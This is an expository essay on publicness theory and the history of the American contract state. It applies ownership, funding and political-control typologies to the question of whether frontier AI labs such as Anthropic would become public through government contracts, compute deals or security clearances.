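# Publicness theory and the contract state as frameworks for classifying frontier AI labs

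## Why legal ownership alone does not settle whether an organisation is public

Publicness, a concept from public administration, is the degree to which political authority influences an organisation, whatever its legal form. Scholars use the concept because classifying organisations by ownership gives odd results. A company may have only private shareholders and still depend on government for most of its money, for permission to sell its product, or for access to the secrets it works with. Such a company is legally private, but that does not establish who decides what it does.

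This difficulty applies to frontier AI labs, the companies that train and sell the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Private parties own all three, directly or through a parent company. Government could gain power over much of their work without buying shares. Whether that would make them public, and to what extent, depends on what "public" means.

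### Four organisations and one legal test

In *Understanding and Managing Public Organizations*, Rainey (2009) classifies organisations by who owns them, who funds them, and whether political institutions or the market mainly control them. Four of his examples show why ownership alone does not settle whether an organisation is public.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics, which compiles official figures on employment and prices, is an ordinary government bureau that the government owns, funds and directs. Shareholders own a private electric utility and customers' payments fund it, but a regulator oversees it and usually has to approve its prices. Grumman, an aircraft maker and defence contractor, had private shareholders but earned most of its revenue from government contracts. IBM is an example of an ordinary software or computer firm, owned by private shareholders and selling to any customer.

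| Organisation | Owner | Main source of money | Main form of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bureau of Labor Statistics | Government | Government | Political |
| Private electric utility | Private | Private | Political |
| Grumman | Private | Government | Market |
| IBM | Private | Private | Market |

Classifying by ownership alone separates the bureau from the three companies, but it groups together companies that operate under quite different conditions. A utility that wants to raise its prices has to persuade a regulator. A contractor like Grumman has to worry about the defence budget because no other customer could replace the government. IBM's managers can drop a product because it does not sell. IBM does hold government contracts, but Rainey places it firmly among private firms because it operates so autonomously. He notes that large corporations of this kind earn most of their revenue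 elsewhere and can stop dealing with government. This matters for classifying the labs, because a contract gives government little influence over a firm that can do without it.

The table puts Grumman under market control, which is questionable. In the same chapter, Rainey reports that some analysts equate defence contractors with government bureaus because the contractors receive so much funding and direction from government. A firm that takes direction from one dominant customer is hardly under market control in the way a grocery chain is. The table's yes-or-no entries can't represent a company that is partly under political direction.

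Ownership is also not always a reliable guide to control. Dijkstra and Van der Meer (2003), in *Disentangling Blurring Boundaries*, point out that a government with a minority of a company's shares can control it if small shareholders hold the rest or if the government's shares carry special rights. Conversely, a government that is the sole shareholder of a limited company acts through the shareholders' meeting and appointments to the supervisory board, which seriously limits its power to intervene.

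### The core and dimensional approaches

The core approach classifies an organisation as public if government owns it and private if not. Merritt, Farnworth and Kienapple (2017), in *Developing Organizational Leaders to Manage Publicness*, credit it with drawing a clear line between the two sectors and providing a simple way to identify public organisations, which makes them easier to compare. Ownership also settles important matters, such as who receives the profits and who may sell the company. Rainey doubts that any sharp boundary exists, but notes that if there were no real difference between the sectors, one could nationalise every industrial firm or put corporate executives on the federal pay scale and expect nothing to change, which few people would.

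The dimensional approach treats ownership, funding and political control as separate things that each vary by degree. On this view, the useful question is how public an organisation is, and in which respects. Merritt (2019), in *What Makes an Organization Public?*, describes the underlying scale as a balance between political and economic authority. Political authority is the power government has over an organisation through law, orders, budgets or conditions. Economic authority comes from owners, investors and paying customers. The utility in the table is subject to a good deal of both, so neither "public" nor "private" describes it well.

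"Political authority" has a second meaning in this literature. Rainey explains it as authority that the political system grants to an organisation to act for the community and make decisions that bind it. A police department has such authority. A defence contractor has almost none, though government may direct much of its work. The standard definition of publicness, as Merritt and his co-authors give it, concerns authority over the organisation, so the contractor can be highly public without any power to command citizens. If a company also acquired that power, it would raise a separate problem of accountability. Dijkstra and Van der Meer find the most serious gaps in democratic accountability among organisations that have public powers and a private legal form, because those who run them answer to members or shareholders rather than to an electorate.

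Three dimensions make up the scale, and Andrews, Boyne and Walker, in *Dimensions of publicness and organizational performance*, name them as ownership, funding and control. In plain words:

- Ownership is about who holds the legal title to the organisation, or the shares in it.
- Funding is about how much of its money comes from government and how much from customers, investors or donors.
- Political control is about which of its decisions government can make, veto or attach conditions to.

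Some accounts, including Merritt's, list regulation instead of control. A regulation applies to every firm within its scope, but control also includes contract clauses and security conditions that may bind only one company. A measure that counted only regulations would miss these.

Differences in the degree of publicness are easiest to see in funding. Nutt and Backoff (1993), in *Organizational Publicness and Its Implications for Strategic Management*, place a fire department funded entirely by budget appropriations at the high end, and find less publicness in a public university that raises two-thirds of its revenue from tuition or research grants. They also report the claim of Barry Bozeman, the scholar most closely associated with the dimensional approach, that all organisations are public because public authority affects every one of them to some extent. They call this "perhaps a bit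 extreme", which is a fair concern. If obeying fire regulations makes a corner shop public, the word no longer distinguishes between organisations. Bozeman's claim is useful only if one also asks how much authority government has over an organisation and which decisions that authority affects.

Publicness can also rise or fall while the owners stay the same. In 2010, Walker and Bozeman gave the example of banks, the "bastions of privateness", which came under much greater political control after the financial crisis. Governments bought shares in some banks, but new rules also applied to banks they had never owned.

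Investors call a company "public" when anyone may buy its shares, and Anthropic filed in October 2026 to list its shares. The listing would not affect its classification here, because *Managing Government Governing Management* (Mintzberg, 1996) counts a company as privately owned whether a few individuals hold it closely or thousands hold it through traded shares. Anthropic's unusual governance arrangement also divides power only among private parties. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, a company made up of Anthropic's seven co-founders would have 50.1% of the votes on most matters put to shareholders, while a trust with five trustees would choose the majority of the board.

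### What a lab needs, and how government could enter

A frontier lab needs capital, chips, electricity, skilled researchers, and permission to sell its models, or at least no order forbidding it. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's prospectus as showing that the company has raised $141 billion. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, the risks listed in the prospectus include dependence on chips made in Taiwan and on a few large technology firms for computing, access to electricity and water, and fast-changing AI laws in many countries.

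Most of these needs make a lab depend on other companies. Anthropic has agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon between May 2026 and April 2036, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. An agreement of that size may constrain Anthropic severely, but the constraint is economic authority because a private supplier imposes it. Dependence makes a lab more public only if the lab depends on government or on a supplier that government can direct. Government directs suppliers through trade restrictions on chips, for example, and these can affect a lab that has no dealings with government.

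Three arrangements could bring political authority into a lab more directly.

Under a government contract, a public agency pays a firm for goods or services on stated terms. The payment makes the firm partly dependent on public money, and the terms may specify how it does the work, who sees the results and what it must not do with them. However, paying a firm does not necessarily give the government close control over it. Dijkstra and Van der Meer, writing about subsidised bodies in fields such as health care and education, observe that governments often set only general guidelines, while the organisation itself makes policy in its daily work. An agency could easily end up in a similar position when it buys a technology that the seller understands better.

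Labs train and run their models on compute, meaning chips, data centres and the electricity to power them. Government could supply some compute from its own machines, offer federal land for a data centre, or decide how soon a site gets electricity. Because officials could withhold any of these, they could also attach conditions to them. A lab would have to negotiate those conditions unless it could get compute elsewhere.

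A facility clearance is a government finding that a company may have access to classified information, subject to conditions on its managers, owners and premises. Those conditions affect decisions that shareholders and directors would otherwise make themselves, such as who may hold a senior post or how much say a foreign investor has. A clearance brings no money, so a measure of publicness based on revenue would not include it.

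None of the three transfers ownership, so a lab could have all of them and remain, on the core approach, exactly as private as before. On the dimensional approach, its publicness would change by an amount that depended on the terms and on how much of the business they covered. A clearance that governs one team's work on one project is much narrower than control over which models the company trains. The experience of older contractors and the present position of the labs give some guide to how far such terms reach in practice.

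### Influence over a lab, influence by a lab, and service to the public

When people call an AI lab "quasi-public", they may mean that government has power over it, that it has power over government, or that its work serves everyone. These are separate claims that need different evidence.

Publicness in the standard sense concerns government's influence over a lab. Establishing it requires naming decisions, such as whether to release a model, whom to sell it to or whom to employ, and showing that government can make them, block them or set conditions on them.

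A lab can also influence government, often through the same channels that government uses to influence the lab. An agency that buys most of what a firm produces can dictate terms to it, but if the agency has no other supplier, it may have to accept the firm's terms. A count of contracts or joint projects therefore shows that the two are close, but not which one controls the other. Rainey's discussion of government-sponsored enterprises shows that an organisation can have close ties to government without being firmly under its control. These enterprises include Fannie Mae, the American mortgage company that government established and whose shares investors traded. Experts on their accountability warned that the enterprises were already fairly independent of political and regulatory control, and could use their resources to become more so.

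Whether a lab serves the public depends on its results. *Putting Together the Publicness Puzzle* (Moulton, 2009) examines what makes an organisation "more likely to provide for public outcomes", rather than what makes it public. Following Moulton, Merritt et al. define public outcomes as goals found in policy mandates, legislators' intentions or opinion polls. An organisation that produces these outcomes has realized publicness. *Integrative Publicness* (Bozeman and Moulton, 2011) makes much the same distinction between empirical publicness, which describes an organisation's mix of political and economic authority, and normative publicness, which concerns public values.

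Government influence over an organisation does not ensure that it serves the public. Merritt and his co-authors report that some scholars object to the usual measures of publicness because they capture only "governmentalness". The objection has force, since officials may direct a company towards something most citizens oppose, and a firm may produce a cheap and useful medicine without any official direction. Mintzberg adds that citizens have no more direct control over state bodies than small shareholders have over a corporation, so even complete government control of a lab would give the public little direct control over its decisions. Moulton concedes that the traditional measures of publicness have at best a modest effect on the results of public programmes, which she attributes to the measures being too narrow to capture the full theory. She rejects the simpler explanation that publicness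 describes organisations well enough but predicts little about what they achieve, though her argument does not rule it out.

Having a large effect on the public is different from being a public organisation. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, who calls the dangers in Anthropic's prospectus a governance issue "with potentially societal consequences". He may well be right, and that would be a reason for government to take an interest. But makers of cars, computers and medicines affect the welfare of whole nations too, as Rainey notes, and a test based on impact would classify most large manufacturers as public.

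Public access can decrease as government control increases. Rainey gives the example of a military base, which serves the nation but is closed to the public. Similarly, a lab that took on classified work would come under more political authority, and outsiders would be able to see less of what it did. Courts also need not follow any of these definitions. *What Is Public? A Clash of Legal and Policy Paradigms* finds a tension between the legal meaning of "public" and the meaning that scholars of administration use. A judge could therefore find that a lab is not a public body even if it ranks high on every measure of political control.

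## Dimensional publicness theory: ownership, funding and political control

The dimensional approach comes from several typologies that scholars published between 1953 and 1988. These scholars all rejected a simple division of organisations into public and private, but they used different dimensions, so a company can look fairly public in one typology and entirely private in another.

### A range between agency and enterprise

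Dahl and Lindblom (1953), in *Politics, Economics, and Welfare*, objected to treating economic policy as a choice between capitalism and socialism. They thought the important choices were among particular "techniques", or ways of organising economic activity, and that there were far more of these than the usual debate allowed. Even the private corporation took many forms, and they argued that one with regulated rates differs from a minimally regulated one in ways that matter for policy.

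Dahl and Lindblom illustrated the variety by drawing a line from unregulated private enterprise to a business that government ran as an ordinary department, such as the post office. They wrote the forms commonly called private above the line, and those commonly called nationalised or socialised below it. The two groups overlapped, so some organisations labelled private stood closer to the government end than some labelled public. They claimed no precision for the diagram, said that it proved nothing, and expected disagreement about where some forms belonged. Besides ownership, they had other ranges in mind, including one from compulsion to voluntary action and another from central to local decision.

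One of Dahl and Lindblom's examples closely anticipates the later theory. The Atomic Energy Commission, the federal body then in charge of American nuclear work, relied on contracts with Union Carbon and Carbide, Tennessee Eastman, General Electric and other companies. Under these contracts, the companies had the same shareholders as before but no longer earned profit in the ordinary sense. They also lost sole control of some of their most important business decisions, since they could not make investment decisions independently and had to negotiate over prices and production. Yet they kept much of the initiative and still decided a wide variety of other matters themselves. Dahl and Lindblom regarded this as a distinctively new form of enterprise, although it resembled wartime contracting.

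Rainey, in *Understanding and Managing Public Organizations*, calls the two ends of the line "enterprises" and "agencies" and explains why Dahl and Lindblom expected them to behave differently. An enterprise earns its revenue by selling a product, which gives it a strong reason to reduce costs. The legislature sets an agency's tasks and funding in separate decisions. The agency's budget usually depends on its previous budget, and the legislature is likely to cut it if the agency becomes more efficient. Because an agency's objectives are hard to measure, officials tend to control it through rigid procedures instead of judging its results. Rainey considers the comparison oversimplified and notes that Dahl and Lindblom did not explain how these traits apply to organisations between the two ends, where most of the difficult cases are.

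A further problem with a single line is that its two ends are defined by different properties. In Rainey's summary, market control makes an organisation an enterprise, while government ownership makes it an agency. A government-owned postal service funded by stamp sales has both properties, so nobody can place it on the line without first deciding which matters more.

### Ownership crossed with funding

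In 1973, Wamsley and Zald replaced the single line with two questions: who owns the organisation, and where does most of its money come from? Each question has a public and a private answer, which gives a grid of four cells. Rainey fills them as follows:

- Government owns and funds the Department of Defense, the Social Security Administration and police departments.
- Government owns the US Postal Service and some utilities, but they get their money from private sources such as sales.
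- Private parties own defence contractors and the Rand Corporation, a research institute, but government supplies most of their money.
- Private parties own IBM, General Motors and grocery chains, and private customers supply most of their money. The YMCA, a charity, is in the same cell.

The grid gives the postal service a place of its own. It also treats contract payments and budget appropriations alike, because only the source of the money counts. Rainey's main criticism of the grid is that it omits regulation. An electric utility whose prices a regulator approves would share a cell with a grocery chain. The grid would reflect a frontier AI lab's government contracts only once they supplied most of its revenue, and it would never reflect a rule about which models the lab may sell.

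### Bozeman's two kinds of authority

Anderson, writing about healthcare, traces the concept of publicness to a 1983 chapter by Bozeman and Straussman, who wanted a way to study the growing diversity of organisations. Bozeman developed the concept in *All Organizations Are Public* (1987). He also used two dimensions, but he treated them as scales instead of yes-or-no questions, and neither is ownership.

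According to Rainey, economic authority on Bozeman's scale increases as owners and managers gain control over the use of their organisation's revenues and assets, and decreases as government gains control over its finances. Political authority is the organisation's own power to make decisions that bind the community. An owner-managed private firm has much economic authority and little political authority, and a tax-funded agency has the reverse. Between these two, Bozeman's chart includes publicly traded companies, companies that depend heavily on government contracts, research universities and government-sponsored enterprises.

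If *e* is an organisation's economic authority and *p* its political authority, publicness increases with *p* and decreases with *e*. An organisation with a higher *p* and a lower *e* than another is therefore the more public of the two. The ranking is unclear when one organisation has more of both. For example, a small club controls few assets and can bind nobody outside it, while a large professional association might control considerable assets and also license the members of its profession. Ranking these two would require a weight *w* and a formula such as *p* − *we*. Rainey says only that publicness depends on the combination of the two authorities, which does not supply a weight. "Twice as public" therefore has no clear meaning on this chart, and even "more public" sometimes depends on a judgement about which kind of authority matters more.

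Bozeman's scales also treat money differently from Wamsley and Zald's grid. If government became the main funder of a research institute but attached no conditions, the institute would move to a different cell in the grid but would hardly move on Bozeman's chart, because its managers would still control how they spent the money.

The chart's political scale measures the power an organisation holds, not the power others hold over it, so government control of a defence contractor can appear only as a loss of economic authority. This works for price controls and spending rules, but poorly for orders about who may hold a senior post or see a technical document, because such orders can leave the company's finances unaffected. Recording them properly requires a separate dimension for political control.

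### Eight combinations

In 1988, Perry and Rainey kept ownership and funding as dimensions and added a third, the mode of social control. An organisation is controlled mainly either by the market or by "polyarchy", meaning government in which elected leaders and many competing groups share power. In practice, control by polyarchy means control by legislatures, executive officials, regulators and courts.

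Three questions with two answers each give eight combinations. The table follows the version that Rainey revised for his 2009 textbook. It cites studies from as late as 2000, so it differs from the 1988 version.

| Type | Owner | Funding | Control | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bureau | Public | Public | Polyarchy | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| Government corporation | Public | Private | Polyarchy | Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation |
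| Government-sponsored enterprise | Private | Public | Polyarchy | Corporation for Public Broadcasting |
| Regulated enterprise | Private | Private | Polyarchy | Private electric utilities |
| Government enterprise | Public | Public | Market | Government printing office that must sell its services to agencies |
| State-owned enterprise | Public | Private | Market | Airbus |
| Government contractor | Private | Public | Market | Grumman |
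| Private enterprise | Private | Private | Market | IBM |

Wamsley and Zald's grid would put the printing office and the Bureau of Labor Statistics in the same cell, because government owns and funds both. The control column separates them, because the printing office has to earn its money by selling printing to agencies, while the bureau receives an appropriation whether or not anyone would buy its statistics.

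The names of the types are less reliable than the three answers, on ownership, funding and political control, that define them. The table's example of a government-sponsored enterprise is the Corporation for Public Broadcasting, which passed federal money to radio and television stations. Elsewhere in the chapter, Rainey uses the term for Fannie Mae, which raised its money from investors. Its funding was therefore private, and the table's criteria would put it with the regulated enterprises.

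Perry and Rainey's scheme covers more than the earlier ones, but it gives up Bozeman's degrees.

### A contractor that changes cell twice

Suppose private shareholders own an aircraft company that sells 80% of its output to the Department of Defense. In Perry and Rainey's table, the company would initially be classified as a government contractor, alongside Grumman.

Congress then sets up a regulator with power to approve the company's prices and designs for every customer. The main form of control over the company changes from the market to polyarchy, which moves it to the same cell as the Corporation for Public Broadcasting. A few years later, the department cancels its orders and airlines take up the capacity. The company's funding is now private, like its ownership, so it moves to the same cell as the electric utilities. Under the core approach, its classification stays the same throughout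 because the same people hold the shares.

The older typologies register these events differently.

| Typology | What it records | The company gains a regulator | The company loses its government customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dahl and Lindblom | Position on a range from agency to enterprise | It moves towards the agency end, by an amount open to dispute | It moves back towards the enterprise end |
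| Wamsley and Zald | Owner and main source of money | No change | Funding changes from public to private |
| Bozeman | Economic and political authority, each by degree | Economic authority falls | Economic authority partly recovers |
| Perry and Rainey | Owner, main source of money and mode of control | Control changes from market to polyarchy | Funding changes from public to private |

Wamsley and Zald's grid implies that the company is less public at the end than it was at the start. In Perry and Rainey's table, the company has exchanged one public entry for another, and the table doesn't show which counts for more. Whether the company has become more public depends on facts that the cells leave out, such as whether the department that bought 80% of the aircraft specified every component or ordered a standard model, and whether the regulator regularly rejects designs or approves everything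 within a week.

Yes-or-no answers also exaggerate some changes and hide others. If government's share of the company's revenue fell from 55% to 45%, the company would move to a different cell, although its managers might barely notice. If the share fell from 95% to 55%, the company would stay in the same cell, although it would have found a second market. Similarly, an AI lab whose government business grew year by year would stay in the same cell until government supplied half its revenue. For a company that is changing, the actual shares and powers are more informative than the cell.

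### From government influence to public results

All four typologies describe an organisation's position, while Moulton's idea of realized publicness is meant to explain results. Her framework adds a different set of causes, institutions that embody public values, which partly predict whether an organisation produces public outcomes. She uses "institutions" as neo-institutional theory, a branch of organisational sociology, does, to mean the rules, relationships and beliefs that shape behaviour.

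She distinguishes three kinds of institution. Regulative institutions are rules with some means of enforcement. Associative institutions work through an organisation's ties to other organisations. Cultural-cognitive institutions are shared beliefs that people take for granted, such as what a respectable lender does.

Moulton applies the framework to mortgage lenders, which are private companies under varying degrees of public influence. One such influence is the Community Reinvestment Act, an American law that encourages banks to lend in poorer neighbourhoods. If a bank under the Act lends more in these neighbourhoods than its competitors do, the Act may be the reason, but the bank may also work with local housing groups, or its staff may have long regarded such lending as part of their job. Researchers who looked only at the Act would credit it with the effect of all three, so Moulton wants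 them to study the institutions in combination.

The framework includes influences that measures of ownership, funding and control would miss, but it stretches the word "publicness", since a shared belief among loan officers is not political authority in any ordinary sense. It can also become circular, because if an organisation counts as public for producing public outcomes, its publicness cannot explain those outcomes. Moulton's approach avoids this only if researchers measure the institutions separately from the outcomes.

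Merritt widened the concept in a similar direction by asking senior managers of mental health and substance abuse treatment facilities what makes an organisation public. The resulting framework links publicness to political authority, but also to "horizontal engagement" and "public engagement", which suggest ties with other organisations and with citizens. The interviews are good evidence of how managers understand the word "public" but weaker evidence of who controls a facility, because a company can consult the public constantly even if government has no power over it.

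Realized publicness also requires a definition of public values. Rainey reports Bozeman's 2007 definition of them as a society's consensus on the rights and benefits citizens should have, the obligations they owe, and the principles on which governments should act. Both public and private organisations can fulfil or violate these values. Bozeman also describes "public value failure", in which neither the market nor government achieves a core public value. One of his examples is an international organ market that leads poor people to sell their own organs to survive. Such a market might be economically efficient, with willing buyers and sellers, and still fail by this standard.

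Agreement is harder to find on less extreme cases. Jørgensen and Bozeman's inventory of public values from the academic literature has seven groups, each containing several values, and some of the values conflict. Bozeman argues that incomplete consensus should not stop people from analysing the public interest. That is reasonable, but two careful assessors could still reach opposite conclusions about the same company's realized publicness because they prioritize different values, such as wide access to a technology and protection from its misuse.

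Two years after Moulton's article, Bozeman and Moulton tried to join research on empirical publicness, which is about authority, with research on normative publicness, which is about public values. They grant that scholars had a very good reason for keeping the two apart. A theory of how organisations behave can be tested against evidence in a way that a theory of what they ought to do cannot, and combining them raises both practical and epistemological problems. Bozeman and Moulton therefore make only modest claims for their "integrative publicness". They offer it partly as a heuristic for people who plan an organisation's strategy, and illustrate it with policies that use technology to promote economic development.

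In such a programme, a manager could ask who has authority over a firm that receives support, and then which public values its work ought to serve. The two answers are useful together only if the manager reaches them separately. If approval of a firm's results raised its score for political authority, a firm could score high by doing good work entirely on its own initiative, and the score would no longer measure how much power government had over it.

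### If every organisation is public

Treating publicness as a matter of degree partly answers the complaint that Bozeman's title, *All Organizations Are Public*, makes the word "public" meaningless. Every company has a size, and we can still distinguish companies by how large they are. However, size can be measured in employees or revenue, while publicness has no agreed unit.

Rainey argues that researchers need to describe how organisations vary, because merely stating that the sectors are not distinct does little good. He also keeps the clear cases for comparison. Researchers can compare agencies that government owns and funds with firms that have private owners, private funding and little regulation, and then ask how hybrids differ from each.

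Nutt and Backoff limit the term more practically. They warn that strategic management methods developed for private firms can mislead managers in public settings, and offer alternatives for organisations with "significant amounts of publicness". This confines the concept to cases in which it would change what a manager does. Someone still has to decide what amount is significant, and the answer may depend on the purpose. Government influence too small to affect a company's strategy might matter a great deal to a foreign customer worried about its data.

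*What Makes Public Organizations Distinctive*, a chapter in a later edition of Rainey's textbook, reports that leading experts on management have dismissed the distinction between public and private organisations as crude or unimportant. Dimensional theory makes the distinction less crude, but a finer description is of little use if the difference has no effects. Similarly, Anderson sees little to gain from further elaborate studies of publicness in healthcare and would prefer research on management and organisation. Whether he is right depends on whether publicness predicts anything, which can only be tested with data on real organisations.

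### How far the dimensions are independent

The eight-cell table gives a good reason to treat ownership, funding and control as separate dimensions. Grumman and the Corporation for Public Broadcasting are both privately owned and government funded, but Grumman is listed under market control and the Corporation under political control. The table also has examples of the other six combinations, so no dimension follows from the other two by definition.

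Ownership, funding and political control may influence each other. Dijkstra and Van der Meer describe the different public-private distinctions as "distinct but interrelated", and argue that political authority in Bozeman's sense depends on an organisation's legal status, legal powers, ownership and funding. An owner can appoint directors, and a funder can attach conditions to its money. Some political control may therefore result from ownership or funding that the classification already counts.

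Adding a company's scores for funding and control risks counting the same thing twice. Suppose an agency becomes a company's largest customer under a contract that also gives it a veto over sales to other buyers. An assessor would record two increases, although the government had signed only one contract. Both increases are real, since the agency could later give up its veto and keep buying, but they are not two independent signs that the government is taking over the company.

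Real events can also change several dimensions at once. The banks that Walker and Bozeman describe came to rely on tax money just as they faced new regulation. If such a bank then lent more cautiously, a researcher could not tell from its position on the scales whether the money or the rules were the cause. To find out, the researcher would need banks that had experienced only one of these changes.

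Bozeman's own two scales overlap in a different way. Government affects both, although their names suggest that one measures the market and the other the state. Economic authority falls whenever government gains control over an organisation's finances, so a single act of government can change it even if no owner or customer has done anything.

The dimensions are still useful, but this is a reason to report each one separately, with a note of the event that changed it, rather than add them into one total.

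### Regulation, purchase and command

Rainey lists laws, regulations, grants, contracts, charters, franchises and ownership as ways governments influence organisations, and the list is incomplete. Recording all of these as amounts of "political control" assumes that they are the same kind of thing.

Dijkstra and Van der Meer give a legal reason to doubt it. In private law, the parties to a transaction are formally equal. Each is free to refuse, and an agreement is enforceable once they make it. Powers under public law are one-sided and are justified as protecting the general interest. Dijkstra and Van der Meer write mainly about continental Europe, where scholars give this division more weight than in the English-speaking world. The practical contrast still applies well enough in the United States, where a company can turn down a contract but not a statute.

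Government purchasing, regulation and command differ in whether the organisation must agree and in how many organisations they cover. A government customer gains influence by agreement, and a company that refuses its terms loses the sale. A regulator applies rules to every company within their scope, whether or not the company agrees. In command, a superior authority tells one particular organisation what to do. Perry and Rainey's two categories, polyarchy and market, do not capture these differences. A bureau whose whole programme is set by the legislature and a utility whose prices are reviewed by a regulator both count as under polyarchy, while government purchasing, as with Grumman, counts as market control.

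A defender of the theory can reply that publicness concerns influence, and that the legal form of an influence is a poor guide to its strength. An agreement can constrain a business more than a regulation does. The Atomic Energy Commission's contractors, for example, gave up independent investment decisions, which many regulated firms keep. A regulation that forbids something no company wanted to do has almost no effect.

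The reply is right about how strong the influence is, but the legal form also affects how long it lasts and who can end it. A contractor that finds other customers can let its government contract expire, and the conditions in it will normally lapse. A company that faces identical restrictions through regulation has to persuade the regulator, the legislature or a court to lift them.

It is therefore better to record political control separately for each decision, noting which government body could intervene, by what legal means, and what would happen if the organisation refused. For example, an AI lab may be barred from supplying a model to a certain customer. If the ban comes from a clause in a defence contract, the lab could escape it by giving up the contract, but an export rule would still apply even if the lab gave up all its government contracts.

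## The contract state and government by proxy: historical and case studies

The contract state is a system in which government performs core functions, especially research, through private firms under contract. Government by proxy is a wider term that also covers other third parties, such as cities that receive federal grants and banks that make government-backed loans. A contract gives government control over part of a company's work only if officials know what to ask for and can tell whether they received it. Scholars of the contract state study what happens when officials cannot do both. Much of the evidence comes from American weapons, nuclear and space programmes after 1940. Scholars disagree about whether contracting extended government's power or gave some of it away.

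### How wartime research contracts became permanent

During the Second World War, the engineer Vannevar Bush ran the Office of Scientific Research and Development, the federal agency that mobilised American science. Owens (1994), in *The Counterproductive Management of Science in the Second World War*, describes how Bush, who disliked large bureaucracies, kept the management of research in Washington and left the work to private contractors, including universities. Unlike the War Industries Board, which had organised industry in the First World War with little more than advisory power, Bush's agency could sign contracts and spend money. Its laboratories' work included radar and the proximity fuse, and it was responsible for the atomic bomb project until the army took over at the end of 1942.

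These contracts were unlike ordinary purchases. In a letter of December 1945 that Owens quotes, Bush explained that neither side of a research contract knows what the research will find or cost. The contract therefore could not contain specifications, go out to competitive bidding or restrict the contractor's methods. The contractor earned its payment by applying its skill and reporting the results, even if the research failed.

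Such terms suit research, but they remove most of the ways a buyer controls a seller. Officials cannot write a specification, compare bids or refuse to pay for failure, but they can still choose the contractor, read its reports and decide whether to continue. Those remaining tasks require someone in government who understands the work.

The arrangement outlasted the war, although no law required it. Guttman (2002) testified to the Senate in *Who's Doing Work for Government* that researchers who returned to private employers kept working with federal money. He quotes a standard text on weapons contracting that called the preference for private firms "essentially an unwritten law", which legislation seemed to contradict. By 1960, firms received 70% of federal research and development money and universities received 5.7%, according to Knott (2025) in *Has Corporate Science Really Declined*.

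Personnel ceilings, which limit the number of civil servants, also encouraged contracting. The law that created NASA provided for federal employees to do the agency's basic work, but it capped their number and let the agency use contractors. When NASA cut federal jobs at its Marshall space centre, employees complained that many contract workers were effectively federal employees. A court of appeals found that NASA had used contracts to overcome the ceilings, and that the law permitted this. Some contracting therefore happened because an agency could not hire more civil servants, whether or not a contractor was the better choice.

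Owens reports that the uncontrolled growth of these partnerships and the failure of civilian oversight disappointed Bush. Owens attributes both problems to the contracts that had allowed Bush to mobilise so quickly.

### Price's federalism by contract

The political scientist Don K. Price viewed the system much more favourably. In *Government and Science* (1954), he called it "federalism by contract". The federal government pays states to run national programmes while the states keep their own governments. Price saw a similar arrangement in the universities and corporations that carried out national programmes under federal contracts but managed themselves.

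According to Guttman's *Government by Contract* (2018), John Corson, a former New Deal official who opened the Washington office of the consulting firm McKinsey, welcomed contracting as a "new form of federalism". Unlike a state government, however, a corporation does not answer to voters.

Price developed the argument in *The Scientific Estate* (1965), writing that contracting had joined economic and political power but had also brought a "diffusion of sovereignty", so government could take on more functions without creating a vast bureaucracy. If government employed every expert it needed, one hierarchy would control both the research and most of the people qualified to criticise it. Under contracts, experts have many employers and can disagree with officials without disobeying a superior.

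Price divided public life into four "estates": scientific, professional, administrative and political. He thought that people searching for truth should have the most freedom from political control and people exercising power the least, and he did not conclude that experts should govern. By this standard, a physicist studying materials would deserve more independence than a contractor choosing which missile to build, even if they worked for the same company.

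### The Bell Report

In 1962, David Bell, President Kennedy's budget director, led a cabinet-level review of research contracting. The participants included the heads of the Defense Department, the Atomic Energy Commission and NASA (Kennedy, 1962, *Letter to the President of the Senate and to the Speaker*). Their agencies depended on contractors, so they had little reason to exaggerate the faults of contracting.

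Bell's panel thought that officials must keep the decisions about what work to do, its objectives, its timetable and cost, and the results to expect (quoted in Coffey, Lackie and Marshall, *Alternative Governance*, 2003). Officials also had to judge whether the work had gone as planned and, if not, find out why.

The panel held that government needed both the formal right to make these decisions and enough technical competence of its own that "outside technical advice does not become defacto technical decisionmaking". An official who signs whatever a contractor recommends still has the legal power to decide, but the contractor has made the decision. A record of political control based only on contract texts would not show this.

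The panel thought government was losing competence. Good scientists had several reasons to leave, because contractors' employees were not subject to federal pay caps or conflict-of-interest rules and were getting more of the interesting work. According to a summary quoted in Acquisition Talk's *Government in-house talent and the Bell Report of 1962* (2021), the panel recommended giving government laboratories significant and challenging work, increasing their directors' authority, loosening civil service rules on assignments and raising salaries.

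Despite these concerns, the panel wanted contracting to continue because it gave the most opportunity for initiative and competing ideas. The panel said it had not tried to resolve the "fundamental philosophical issues" about what is public and what is private. Guttman considers this a retreat from the panel's own findings. That is a little harsh, because the panel did have a practical answer. The government would keep contracting but make its own jobs attractive enough to retain people who could oversee the contractors. This depended on later governments making the jobs that attractive.

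A subcommittee of the Defense Science Board (1962), which advises the Pentagon, largely agreed with the panel's warning, and the House Committee on Government Operations (1963) held hearings on how the Defense Department and NASA had responded. Coffey and his co-authors estimate that perhaps 100 major studies of government laboratories followed over the next 40 years, most repeating Bell's findings, and they conclude that little changed. They had an interest in this conclusion because they were arguing for laboratory reform with support from the Office of Naval Research. Still, the number of repeated studies suggests that the problem persisted.

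### Nieburg and the power of contractors

H. L. Nieburg, a political scientist at the University of Wisconsin, thought contracting had changed who held power. In "The Contract State," an article in *Dissent*, he argued that the government contract had come to rival taxes, tariffs, subsidies and direct regulation in its effect on American life. He thought political leaders missed this because they treated each contract as an isolated purchase. Like Price and Corson, he called the result a kind of federalism, but he was far more worried about it.

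Nieburg's *In the Name of Science* (1966) made the case at length. Kirkus Reviews (1966) summarised its main thesis as the growth of an "inner society" of military and industrial interests with great private economic power and influence over public decisions. Nieburg used testimony by Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, to explain how government had weakened. Wiesner had tried to bring good scientists into the agencies, but the best were still leaving and the next rank followed them, so an agency could stay fully staffed and spend its budget while losing the people who made it competent.

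Bell's panel and Nieburg agreed about much of this but drew different conclusions. The panel saw a staffing problem that better pay and more interesting work could solve. Nieburg thought contractors benefited from government's weakness and had the political influence to preserve it. His claim is stronger, and showing that scientists left government is not enough to establish it. It would also require evidence that contractors obtained decisions that well-informed officials would have refused.

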